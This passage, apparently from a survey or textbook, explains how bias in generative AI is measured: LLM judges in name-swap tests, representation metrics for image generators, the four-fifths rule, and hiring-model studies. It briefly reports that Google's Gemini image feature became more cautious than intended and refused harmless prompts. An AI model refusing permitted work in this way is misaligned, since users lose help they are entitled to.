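All these results depend on GPT-4o's ratings of harmful stereotypes. To check those ratings, the researchers gave a varied group of paid online raters nearly the same instructions and asked them to judge a sample of pairs from public chats. The gender sample contained 50 pairs. For each racial comparison, half the raters came from each of the two groups being compared. The table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and the average human rating, and how often the two pointed in the same direction. Besides GPT-4o, it includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of six outside models the researchers tried as judges.

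| Comparison | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: same direction | Llama: correlation | Llama: same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 | 87% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 | 46% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 | 58% |

GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute for a panel of people in gender comparisons, where male and female raters largely agreed with each other. It is a poor substitute in comparisons of Hispanic and white names, so the study provides little evidence about bias between those groups. Eloundou and co-authors conclude that models from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. That is true overall, but Llama's correlation for Hispanic names was twice as high as GPT-4o's, so an auditor might do better to choose a judge separately for each comparison. The human average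 can also be wrong. The researchers suggest that a language model may have learned about stereotypes that many raters have never encountered.

Outsiders cannot repeat the main study exactly because its chats are private. They can repeat the part that used public chats, or apply the method to any chatbot that receives a name.

### A harder test for newer models

OpenAI has since turned the study into a routine check before release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for three models released in July 2026, describes the current version, and the card for GPT-5.5 also includes a first-person fairness evaluation. The user now gives a name in the conversation, for example by opening with "Hi, I'm Ashley", and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." OpenAI still uses GPT-4o, by then an old model, to compare the answers to men's and women's names.

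The test uses just over 600 prompts, which OpenAI picked because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. OpenAI estimates that they are about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten and reports that as the predicted difference in normal use. The card shows the three models' scores only in a chart, with no figures or discussion in the text.

Hard prompts make the test more sensitive, since nearly every score on ordinary prompts would be close to zero. But the selection favours newer models. If a new model were as biased as GPT-4o mini, but on different prompts, it would do well on these 600 and the test would miss its bias elsewhere. The factor of ten may not hold for a new model either. If its bias on the hard prompts were only five times its bias on ordinary ones, the 5% would correspond to 1% in normal use, twice the reported figure. The published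 test also compares only men's and women's names, so it provides no evidence about race, where the original judge was weakest.

### When identical answers are wrong

A swap test assumes that the right answer is the same for both people, which is not always true. The US military draft applies only to men, and a doctor who hears of abdominal pain will consider pregnancy for only some patients. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has too often treated every distinction between groups as discrimination. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. One of them requires a model to be equally willing to date people of any age or gender.

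Their own test consists of eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half the questions the groups differ in a way that matters, and in the other half they don't. Four benchmarks are descriptive, meaning the questions have factual answers. They cover religion by country, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law, and which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum. In one legal question, a clothing shop bans headwear for its staff, and the model must choose what the shop may forbid a job applicant to wear to an interview. The options are a baseball cap, a hijab, or either one because the shop need not make exceptions. The right answer is only the cap, because US employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

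The other four benchmarks are normative, so their answers depend on values. Their questions are about which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful, which of two offensive phrases is worse, which groups deserve extra recruitment efforts, and who should avoid wearing a particular piece of traditional dress. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject some of the "correct" answers. The researchers accept this, and recommend that users choose the benchmarks that match their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

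They use two scores:

DiffAware = correct group chosen / all questions where the groups differ

CtxtAware = correct group chosen / (correct group chosen + distinctions made where there should be none)

Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly distinguishes between the groups in 200 of the 1,000 where they don't. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Random guessing gives a third on both. A model that always answers "no difference" has a DiffAware of 0, although it would pass any test that rewards identical treatment.

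Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o were the fairest on two popular earlier benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores, but DiffAware scores did not correlate with capability, so newer models may not have improved on DiffAware without specific training.

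The researchers tested three of the larger models with four published prompts designed to reduce bias, such as an instruction to give an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes. The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on the normative benchmarks. A model that had correctly identified an occupation in which women were overrepresented would then answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because the prompts made models more willing to grant one group's claim instead of denying both. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models also drew distinctions where they should not have. A developer who adds a debiasing instruction to improve a name-swap score may therefore make some factual answers wrong.

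These are multiple-choice questions that state the groups openly, so they do not show how a chatbot should respond to a name. The benchmarks also leave out medicine. A name is weak evidence of a user's sex, so a careful answer about abdominal pain would ask about pregnancy or cover both possibilities, whatever the user's name. Identical answers to Ashley and Anthony can therefore be right. Once users have stated their sex, the right answers for a woman and a man differ, and a swap test can no longer treat zero difference as the ideal for this question. OpenAI's score avoids part of the problem because it counts only differences that the judge considers harmful stereotypes. It would not penalise a difference that the judge recognised as justified, but it would also not penalise a model for failing to make one.

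### What else a name suggests

Names can suggest age and social background as well as gender and race. In the United States, Brian was most popular around the 1970s and Ashley around 1990, so a model may infer that Brian is older. Some names are also more common among the children of wealthy or highly educated parents. If a chatbot explains a mortgage more simply to Ashley than to Brian, the cause could be gender, age or both.

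Choosing names at random from a long list, as OpenAI did, prevents one unusual name from determining the result. It does not help if the women's names belong to younger people on average than the men's, because that difference remains however many names the list contains. An evaluator can reduce such differences by matching the lists on year of birth and parents' education. Matching matters less when the question is whether a user's name changes the answer, because a gap in the answers is then real whatever causes it, though it may not be gender bias.

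Many groups have no typical names. To test for bias based on disability or sexual orientation, an evaluator has to state the attribute in the prompt, and a stated attribute is more likely than a name to be relevant to the answer.

### Small averages and large gaps

As in the test of GPT-2's job completions, an average can hide large gaps on individual prompts. If one prompt in 430 had the ECE gap of 0.43 and all the others had none, the average would be 0.001. Students who sent that prompt would still get very different suggestions depending on their names. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Scores of 0.43 and −0.43 on two prompts average to zero, although the name strongly affects both answers.

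Reporting results by task, as Eloundou and co-authors did, partly solves this and revealed the bias in stories. An evaluator could also ignore the signs and average the sizes of the gaps, but then gaps caused by chance no longer cancel out. Suppose a fair model gives each of two answers half the time, and the evaluator collects ten answers per name for every prompt. The two names' rates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average by chance. With 1,000 answers per name, the figure falls below two points. Finding the individual prompts with large gaps therefore takes far more answers per prompt than estimating the overall average.

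## How often each group appears: statistical parity in generated outputs

A name-swap test works by changing an identity cue in the prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" has no such cue, so the evaluator runs it many times, labels the person in each image by group, and compares each group's share with a reference distribution.

Yamani and Baslyman (2024) connect this procedure to statistical parity by treating the generated images as a selection of people. An image generator then satisfies parity if a person's group does not affect their chance of appearing in the images. Because there is no pool of applicants to compare the images with, the result depends on the reference distribution.

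### Equalized and matching generative odds

Write πₐ for group a's share of the outputs and δ for a tolerance that the evaluator chooses. A model satisfies equalized generative odds if every group appears about equally often:

|πₐ − π_b| ≤ δ, for every pair of groups a and b.

It satisfies matching generative odds if every group appears about as often as in the reference distribution, where its share is rₐ:

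|πₐ − rₐ| ≤ δ, for every group a.

Vérine and colleagues introduced both names in 2026 because the field had no standard terms. They take rₐ from the target distribution the model should imitate, but the formula works with any reference. The practice predates the names. Vérine and colleagues credit Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) with popularising the view of fairness as equal representation among generated samples. Choi and co-authors (2020) reweighted a model's training data to bring its outputs closer to that goal.

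Suppose a model produces 100 pictures of doctors, of whom 70 are white, 20 Asian, 6 Black and 4 from other groups. The largest gap between two groups' shares is 0.66, so the model fails equalized generative odds at any reasonable tolerance. With matching generative odds, a tolerance δ that looks strict can be lax for small groups. If a group's reference share is 4% and δ is 0.05, the model passes even if the group never appears in its outputs.

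### Measuring the distance

Most studies report one number for the distance between the output shares p and the reference shares r. Four distances are common:

- L1 = Σ |pₐ − rₐ|
- L2 = √Σ (pₐ − rₐ)²
- Total variation = ½ L1 (used earlier to compare two students' answers)
- Kullback-Leibler divergence = Σ pₐ ln(pₐ / rₐ)

If the reference is equal shares, each group should have 25 of the 100 doctors. The observed shares differ from 0.25 by 0.45, −0.05, −0.19 and −0.21. The absolute differences add up to 0.90, and the total variation distance is half of that, 0.45. This means 45 of the 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group to make the shares equal.

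The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.25) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.25) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.25) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.25) = 0.721 − 0.045 − 0.086 − 0.073,

or about 0.52 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It measures how strongly an average picture from the model counts as evidence that the pictures do not come from the reference distribution.

The same 100 pictures get very different scores against other references. The table includes an invented national population and a set of shares for doctors from *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026). The paper's system uses a language model to estimate the make-up of a profession, with sources and a confidence level, and then rewrites the user's prompt to produce groups in those proportions.

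| Reference | White | Asian | Black | Other | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Invented population | 60% | 6% | 14% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Doctors | 55.2% | 19.7% | 5.8% | 19.3% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

With a limit of 0.2 on total variation, the model passes only when its outputs are compared with the actual makeup of the medical profession. The choice of comparison also changes which groups appear underrepresented. The share of generated doctors who are Black is 19 percentage points below an equal share and 8 points below the Black share of the population, but it matches the Black share of the profession. The share who are Asian is 5 points below an equal share but 14 points above the Asian share of the population.

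The result also depends on the distance used. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the outputs include a group whose reference share is zero. Some researchers swap p and r, which makes it infinite when a group in the reference never appears in the outputs. Even when the reference is equal shares, the largest possible value varies with the number of groups, so *T2ISafety* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, divides the divergence by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of groups. For the doctors, this gives 0.52/1.39, or 0.37. The undivided figure is the same logarithm minus the Shannon entropy, a measure of diversity. The maximum for L2 also varies, from 0.707 for two groups to 0.866 for four.

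Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested how much labelling errors distort several distance measures. They drew sets of celebrity photographs with known group shares, had an imperfect classifier label them, and compared the resulting distance with the true one. They used 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups and scaled every measure from 0 to 1. When all the photographs showed one group, L1 had the smallest error, 0.19 on average. When the shares were equal, L1 had an error of 0.085, while specificity, which measures only how concentrated the shares are, had an error of 0.028. No measure was best in every case, so they recommended an average of L1 and specificity.

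They considered only equal shares as a reference, and their recommendation does not work well for unequal ones. Specificity is calculated from the shares sorted by size, regardless of which group each belongs to. If the reference is 70% women and the model produces 70% men, specificity shows no difference. An evaluator with an unequal reference would do better to report total variation together with each group's own gap.

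### Equal shares, the population, the occupation or the training data

Equal shares are the usual default because they require no statistics. Nizam and Davis's system falls back on an even spread of skin tones for prompts such as "a smiling person", for which no reliable figures exist. The moral argument for equal shares is that pictures influence people's ideas of who belongs in a job, and that past discrimination should not decide who appears in them. A model that shows 87% of nurses as women fails this standard, even though that is women's share of registered nurses in the United States. The required shares also depend on how the evaluator divides people into groups. With four racial groups, Asians should make up 25% of the people shown. If the evaluator splits them into East and South Asians, there are five groups, and the two together should make up 40%.

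A population reference gives each person equal weight, rather than each group, so a group twice as large appears twice as often. It rules out segregation by occupation, since women would make up about half of both the nurses and the mechanics. But it allows a group that makes up 1% of the population to appear in only one picture out of 100. It also requires choosing a population, and an American audience differs greatly from a global one.

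Someone illustrating an article about the labour market may want the images to match the real share of men and women in each occupation. By this standard, a model may show almost no female mechanics, but it may not exaggerate the imbalance. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion with both equal shares and US workforce figures. Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures. In the three older models, women made up 12% to 20% of the pilots, far below half but above their 9% share of real pilots. A developer would have to raise the share of women to reach equal shares, but lower it to match the workforce.

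Choosing a workforce figure for comparison also takes judgment, because a prompt rarely matches a statistical category. Women are about 29% of US janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% for "cleaner". For "scientist", they used 48%, which combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%).

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, raise a moral objection to using occupational shares as the reference. Only 5% of US lawyers are Black, and a model that reproduces this figure can reinforce the exclusion behind it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, add that a statistic about a group does not justify a conclusion about an individual. Their benchmark rewards a model for correctly answering which group has the highest crime rate,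 but also for not relying on that answer when asked to draw a likely shoplifter. A request for a picture of one doctor is more like the request to draw a shoplifter than the factual question, which weakens the case for occupational shares unless the user asks what the profession looks like.

Vérine and colleagues' definition compares a model's outputs with its training data. A generative model learns to imitate its data, so a gap between the two shows that the model has added a distortion. This comparison can help a developer find the cause of a bias. It is a weak standard of fairness, though, because a model can meet it while reproducing any imbalance already in the data. One of their data sets, of Wikipedia biographies, is about 75% male, and a model that wrote three biographies of men for every one of a woman would match it. Outsiders also can't apply this standard to a model whose training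 data are secret.

Whichever reference evaluators pick, they have to make the comparison prompt by prompt, because nearly equal shares overall can hide almost complete segregation by occupation. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) tested the image generators Ideogram and DALL·E 3 against Finnish employment statistics. Women appeared in 52.6% of Ideogram's pictures overall, but they were 98.3% of the people in occupations where over 90% of workers are women, and 7.6% in those where under 10% are. DALL·E 3 failed against any reference, since women made up only 3.2% of the people in its gender-balanced occupations.

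Nizam and Davis conclude that no reference is correct for everyone, and ask only that developers declare a target and measure how closely the outputs follow it. They admit that a developer could still declare a biased target. US law is another reason not to impose a target. Mucher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and that a public body that required an AI company to meet demographic targets might be compelling its speech. They argue that publishing the measurements is easier to defend.

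Reporting results against several references also shows when the choice of reference matters. It changes the conclusion for pilots but not for cleaners or scientists, because the four Stable Diffusion models showed women as 8% to 20% of cleaners and 1% to 18% of scientists, below even the figures for janitors and physicists.

### Comparing 45,000 images with the census

Mucher and colleagues wrote 150 prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", with 50 each for occupations, US places and surnames. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the person in each image as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. They then compared each prompt's shares with its own reference from US Census data. The table shows the average total variation distance.

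| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Even for the two better models, about 31 of every 100 images would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. Opposite errors cancelled out in Ideogram's total, but they could not do so here because the researchers calculated a distance for each prompt before averaging.

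All three models showed too few Black people. Of about 15,000 images from Imagen, a Google model, Gemini labelled only 172 as showing Black people. Imagen fell below the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Flux and Imagen showed too many white people, while Stable Diffusion showed too few white people and too many Asian chief executives and actors. The distance was small, below 0.1 in every model, for the surnames "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", which strongly suggest a national origin.

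Stable Diffusion's last place in the table depends on using an American reference distribution. Mucher and colleagues note that a global distribution would include a much larger share of Asians and be closer to the model's output. The model's images also had the widest range of skin tones. A company with customers around the world might therefore prefer Stable Diffusion despite its rank.

The figures describe these prompts more than ordinary use, because the researchers chose occupations, places and surnames in which each racial group is especially common, and asked for plain ID-style portraits. The labels were also least reliable for Hispanic people, whom even the human reviewers often classified differently.

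### When the prompt fixes the group

In February 2024, Gemini drew criticism for historical pictures made with a three-week-old feature. The pictures included racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white versions of the US Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Google switched the feature off on 22 February.

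A day later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and may want to see a range when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog. But it had failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, including historical scenes and requests that name a group, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog". Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

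In these terms, Google applied a reference meant for open prompts to prompts that were not open. If the 70-20-6-4 split came from 100 pictures of the Founding Fathers, the reference would be 100% white, so the total variation distance would be 0.30 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence would be infinite. For doctors, the total variation distance between the same split and the profession's makeup was only 0.15.

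Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, reproduced the problem in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They asked for pictures of 756 groups of people in historical events, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse gender / racial groups". With the phrase, DALL·E 3's accuracy about which racial groups had been present fell from 65% to about 56%. Its pictures showed on average 1.3 too many racial groups without the phrase and about two too many with it, though errors by the program that classified the faces may account for part of the excess.

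Accuracy rose to about 69% when a language model first looked up the participants on Wikipedia and added the facts to the prompt. This was higher than the accuracy with no diversity instruction. A model with the relevant facts can therefore follow such an instruction without losing accuracy, at least where the historical record is clear.

A developer can also err in the other direction. In January 2026, Balestrio (2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four open prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". A face-analysis program classified the people in 95.9% of Gemini's 1,600 pictures and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It classified no one in Gemini's pictures as Black. Women made up 93.7% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 29.4% in GPT's. Raghavan had said users may want a range of people for requests like these. Balestrio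 used Google's developer interface, so the Gemini app may behave differently.

### Conditional fairness

The fairness definition in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) applies to one kind of content at a time, such as pictures of successful business leaders, and only to prompts that leave the group open. The prompt "a poor person" leaves gender and age open. "An economically disadvantaged young lady" specifies both, so the system should draw a young woman as requested.

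For the remaining pictures, Cheng and colleagues required every group to appear within the first β relevant pictures, and again within β pictures of each appearance, instead of setting a target share. They tested ChatGPT connected to DALL·E 3, using sequences of at least 40 pictures. For business leaders, each gender appeared often enough to meet this requirement with a β of about 5. For poor people, women appeared less often and the smallest β that worked was between 13 and 20, a difference that a single fairness score for the model would have hidden.

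Cheng and colleagues also describe a program that enforces the rule. It keeps a counter for each group, starting at β (for example, 50). After every relevant picture, it resets the counter of the group that appeared and lowers the others by one. When a group is about to miss its deadline, the program adds "show this group" to the next open prompt. It leaves all other prompts unchanged, so it interferes less than a blanket instruction to be diverse.

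A deadline is a much weaker requirement than equal shares. With four groups and β set to 50, three of the groups need to appear only once in every 50 pictures, so a split of 94%, 2%, 2% and 2% can pass. Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups' long-run shares is at most 1 − k/β, where k is the number of groups, or 0.92 here. For two genders and a deadline of 5, the limit is 0.6, which is the gap between 80% men and 20% women.

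The harder problem is deciding which prompts are open. Cheng and colleagues formally define a prompt as closed if the model's picture always shows a particular group. Taken literally, this definition exempts the worst bias from the requirement. In Gupta and Brown's audit, up to 100% of a model's programmers were men, and "programmer" would be a closed prompt for a model that never draws a female programmer. The Founding Fathers would count as an open prompt for Gemini, because it drew them in several races. The definition needs a judgement about what the prompt means, independent of what the model draws. Cheng and colleagues' software gets this judgement from a separate language model, which would have to use historical context to recognise that "a German soldier in 1943" restricts who should appear.

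## The disparate impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

When a generative model screens job applicants, an evaluator can compare selection rates, because the number of applicants and the number picked are known for each group. Generated pictures have no selection rates. The disparate impact ratio is the selection rate of a less selected group divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and under the four-fifths rule a value below 0.8 is a warning sign. The classifier in the hiring example picked 50% of one group and 32% of the other, so its ratio is 0.64.

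### From Griggs to a formula

The ratio comes from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was closely related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that intent was not necessary, because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group.

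*Griggs* did not specify how large a difference between groups had to be to show disparate impact. A panel of professionals in California proposed the 80% threshold in 1971, and four federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

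A low ratio starts a legal inquiry but does not settle it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that opposes the doctrine as agencies have applied it, sets out the inquiry's three steps. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. A lifting test for firefighters might therefore select few women and still be lawful.

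Computer scientists took over only the first step. Feldman and co-authors (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, wrote C for the decision and X for the sensitive attribute, with X = 0 for the protected group. A set of decisions has disparate impact, by their definition, if

Pr(C = yes | X = 0) / Pr(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ 0.8.

They also showed that if no program can work out an applicant's group from the other information in the file, no classifier that uses only that information can have a disparate impact. This condition rarely holds for résumés, since names, colleges and club memberships all give clues. The ratio doesn't account for justification, so an audit that reports "disparate impact" based on the ratio covers only part of the legal test.

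### Five shortlists

Suppose a model shortlists 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below the threshold. To see whether chance could explain the difference, an evaluator can calculate a z-score:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the model had no tendency to favour either group, a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about 5% of the time. Here p is 0.525 and the z-score is 0.15/0.0706, or about 2.1. The table compares this shortlist with four others.

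| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | fails | 2.1 |
| 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | fails | 0.9 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | passes | 4.3 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.95 | passes | 4.2 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 0.75 | fails | 0.9 |

The second employer has the same rates as the first, but with only 20 applicants in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the model had shortlisted one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the employer would have passed.

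With 10,000 applicants in each group, chance no longer plausibly explains a three-percentage-point gap. The ratio still easily passes the four-fifths rule, although 300 more women would have been shortlisted at the men's rate. The z-score has the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. An audit therefore needs both the ratio, to measure the size of the difference, and the z-score, to measure the strength of the evidence for it.

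The last two rows show that the ratio depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. In the fourth row, the model rejects 5% of men and 10% of women. Women are twice as likely to be rejected, but the ratio of selection rates still passes because nearly everyone is selected. A filter that removes a few applicants from a large pool will therefore almost always pass, even if most of those it removes belong to one group. For such a filter, the evaluator should also report the rejection rates. In the fifth row, selection is rare, and the ratio fails even though the selection rates differ by only half a percentage point.

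Comparing many groups also makes it more likely that a fair model will fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Suppose an audit combines two genders with six racial groups, and each of the 12 combinations has 100 applicants, all with a 50% chance of selection. By luck alone, the highest observed rate will typically be about 58% and the lowest about 42%. The ratio is then 0.72, so a model that treats every group equally would usually fail.

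### Scores, rankings and several stages

Language models often score or rank applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. The right cut-off is the number of people the employer will interview. The ratio can vary widely with this choice. Suppose a model ranks ten men and ten women, with one woman in the top five, four in the top ten and seven in the top 15. If the employer interviews five people, the selection rate is 10% for women and 40% for men, which gives a ratio of 0.25. For ten interviews the ratio is 0.67, and for 15 it is 0.88.

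Small gaps can also compound across the stages of a hiring process. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women's overall selection rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73 of men's, which is below the 0.8 threshold. An employer could therefore fail the rule overall even if it bought three tools that each passed an audit.

The disparate impact ratio applies to recommendations only when the model chooses from a known list. If a recruiter gives the model 200 profiles and asks for the best ten, each group has a selection rate. The recruiter can't calculate those rates after asking the model to name ten good engineers from memory, because the pool of candidates is unknown.

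### What résumé studies have found

Most résumé studies are name-swap tests, so they detect disparate treatment. To measure disparate impact, an evaluator has to run the tool on real applicants, whose records differ. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), a test of 12 models on 40 job descriptions, notes that candidates from prestigious institutions often receive preferential treatment. A model with that preference could ignore names and still have a low ratio if members of one group attend such institutions less often. Removing names would not correct this. The preprocessing in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) masks personal information before a model receives the résumé, so the model can't react to a name but can still react to a college.

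Early results conflicted. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found that three embedding models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. That figure is a share of comparisons between groups, so it provides neither a selection rate for women nor a disparate impact ratio. In 2025, An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

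In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the broadest recent comparison of models, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advertisement, they created up to four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model considered each candidate separately and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

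The two decisions in a pair concern the same résumé, so the z-score for independent groups doesn't apply. Gao and his colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the two decisions differ:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, just the white-named candidate got an interview in 953 pairs (b), and just the Black-named candidate did in 443 (c). The gap is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. The test statistic is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

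Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Similarly, for gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with complete data favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

Whether such gaps would breach the four-fifths rule depends on how often the model selects applicants for interview. The largest racial gap, 3.01 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, pushes the ratio below 0.8 only if the favoured group's interview rate is under about 15%. Human employers had a gap of about the same size in a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). Because callbacks were rare, that gap meant white-sounding names received 50% more of them, a ratio of 0.67. A model that selects half of all applicants could have the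 same gap and a ratio of 0.94.

Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. For GPT-4o mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

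Part of this gap comes from the wording, because the men's versions used words such as "decisive" and the women's versions used words such as "empathetic". In a further test on 300 résumés, the researchers varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the ordinary role, but for only one in the senior role. Where they had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

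### Why the results conflict

To explain the reversal, Gao and his colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced patterns in its training text, that developers then over-corrected, and that the newest training methods have moved models towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since the racial gap goes from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 0.61 in favour of Black names and then to no significant gap. But the study includes only one model from 2023 and doesn't compare any model before and after the later training. The gaps also vary a good deal in size among models of similar age.

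Age cannot explain all the differences, because the task also matters. Gao and his colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 invited women to interview more often than men, by 2.12 points. In the study by Keita and colleagues, a DeepSeek model, perhaps a different version, gave men higher salary estimates. A model might well invite women more often and still give them lower salary estimates. The disparate impact ratio would capture only the difference in invitations, because it compares selection rates and a salary estimate is not a selection.

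The prompt and the job advertisement can also change which group a model favours. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once they added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. A 12-point gap fails the four-fifths rule whenever the favoured group's rate is below 60%. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) contrasts two other studies. Rozado found that nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions, while Sivakaminathan and Musi found that, in male-dominated fields, ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the job advertisements' gendered language, which emphasised leadership and technical skill.

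A comparison between groups can also miss an effect that they share. If a model penalises both groups equally, the ratio is 1. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name, and one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job a lower score with either a male or a female name than with none.

Given these findings, it is unsafe to assume that a result for one hiring tool applies to another. An employer needs to test its own model and prompt on the type of job it is filling, and test again when any of these changes.

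### Generated images have no applicants

If women appear in 20% of a model's portraits and men in 80%, dividing the women's share by the men's gives 0.25. Treating this figure as a ratio of selection rates assumes that equal numbers of men and women applied.

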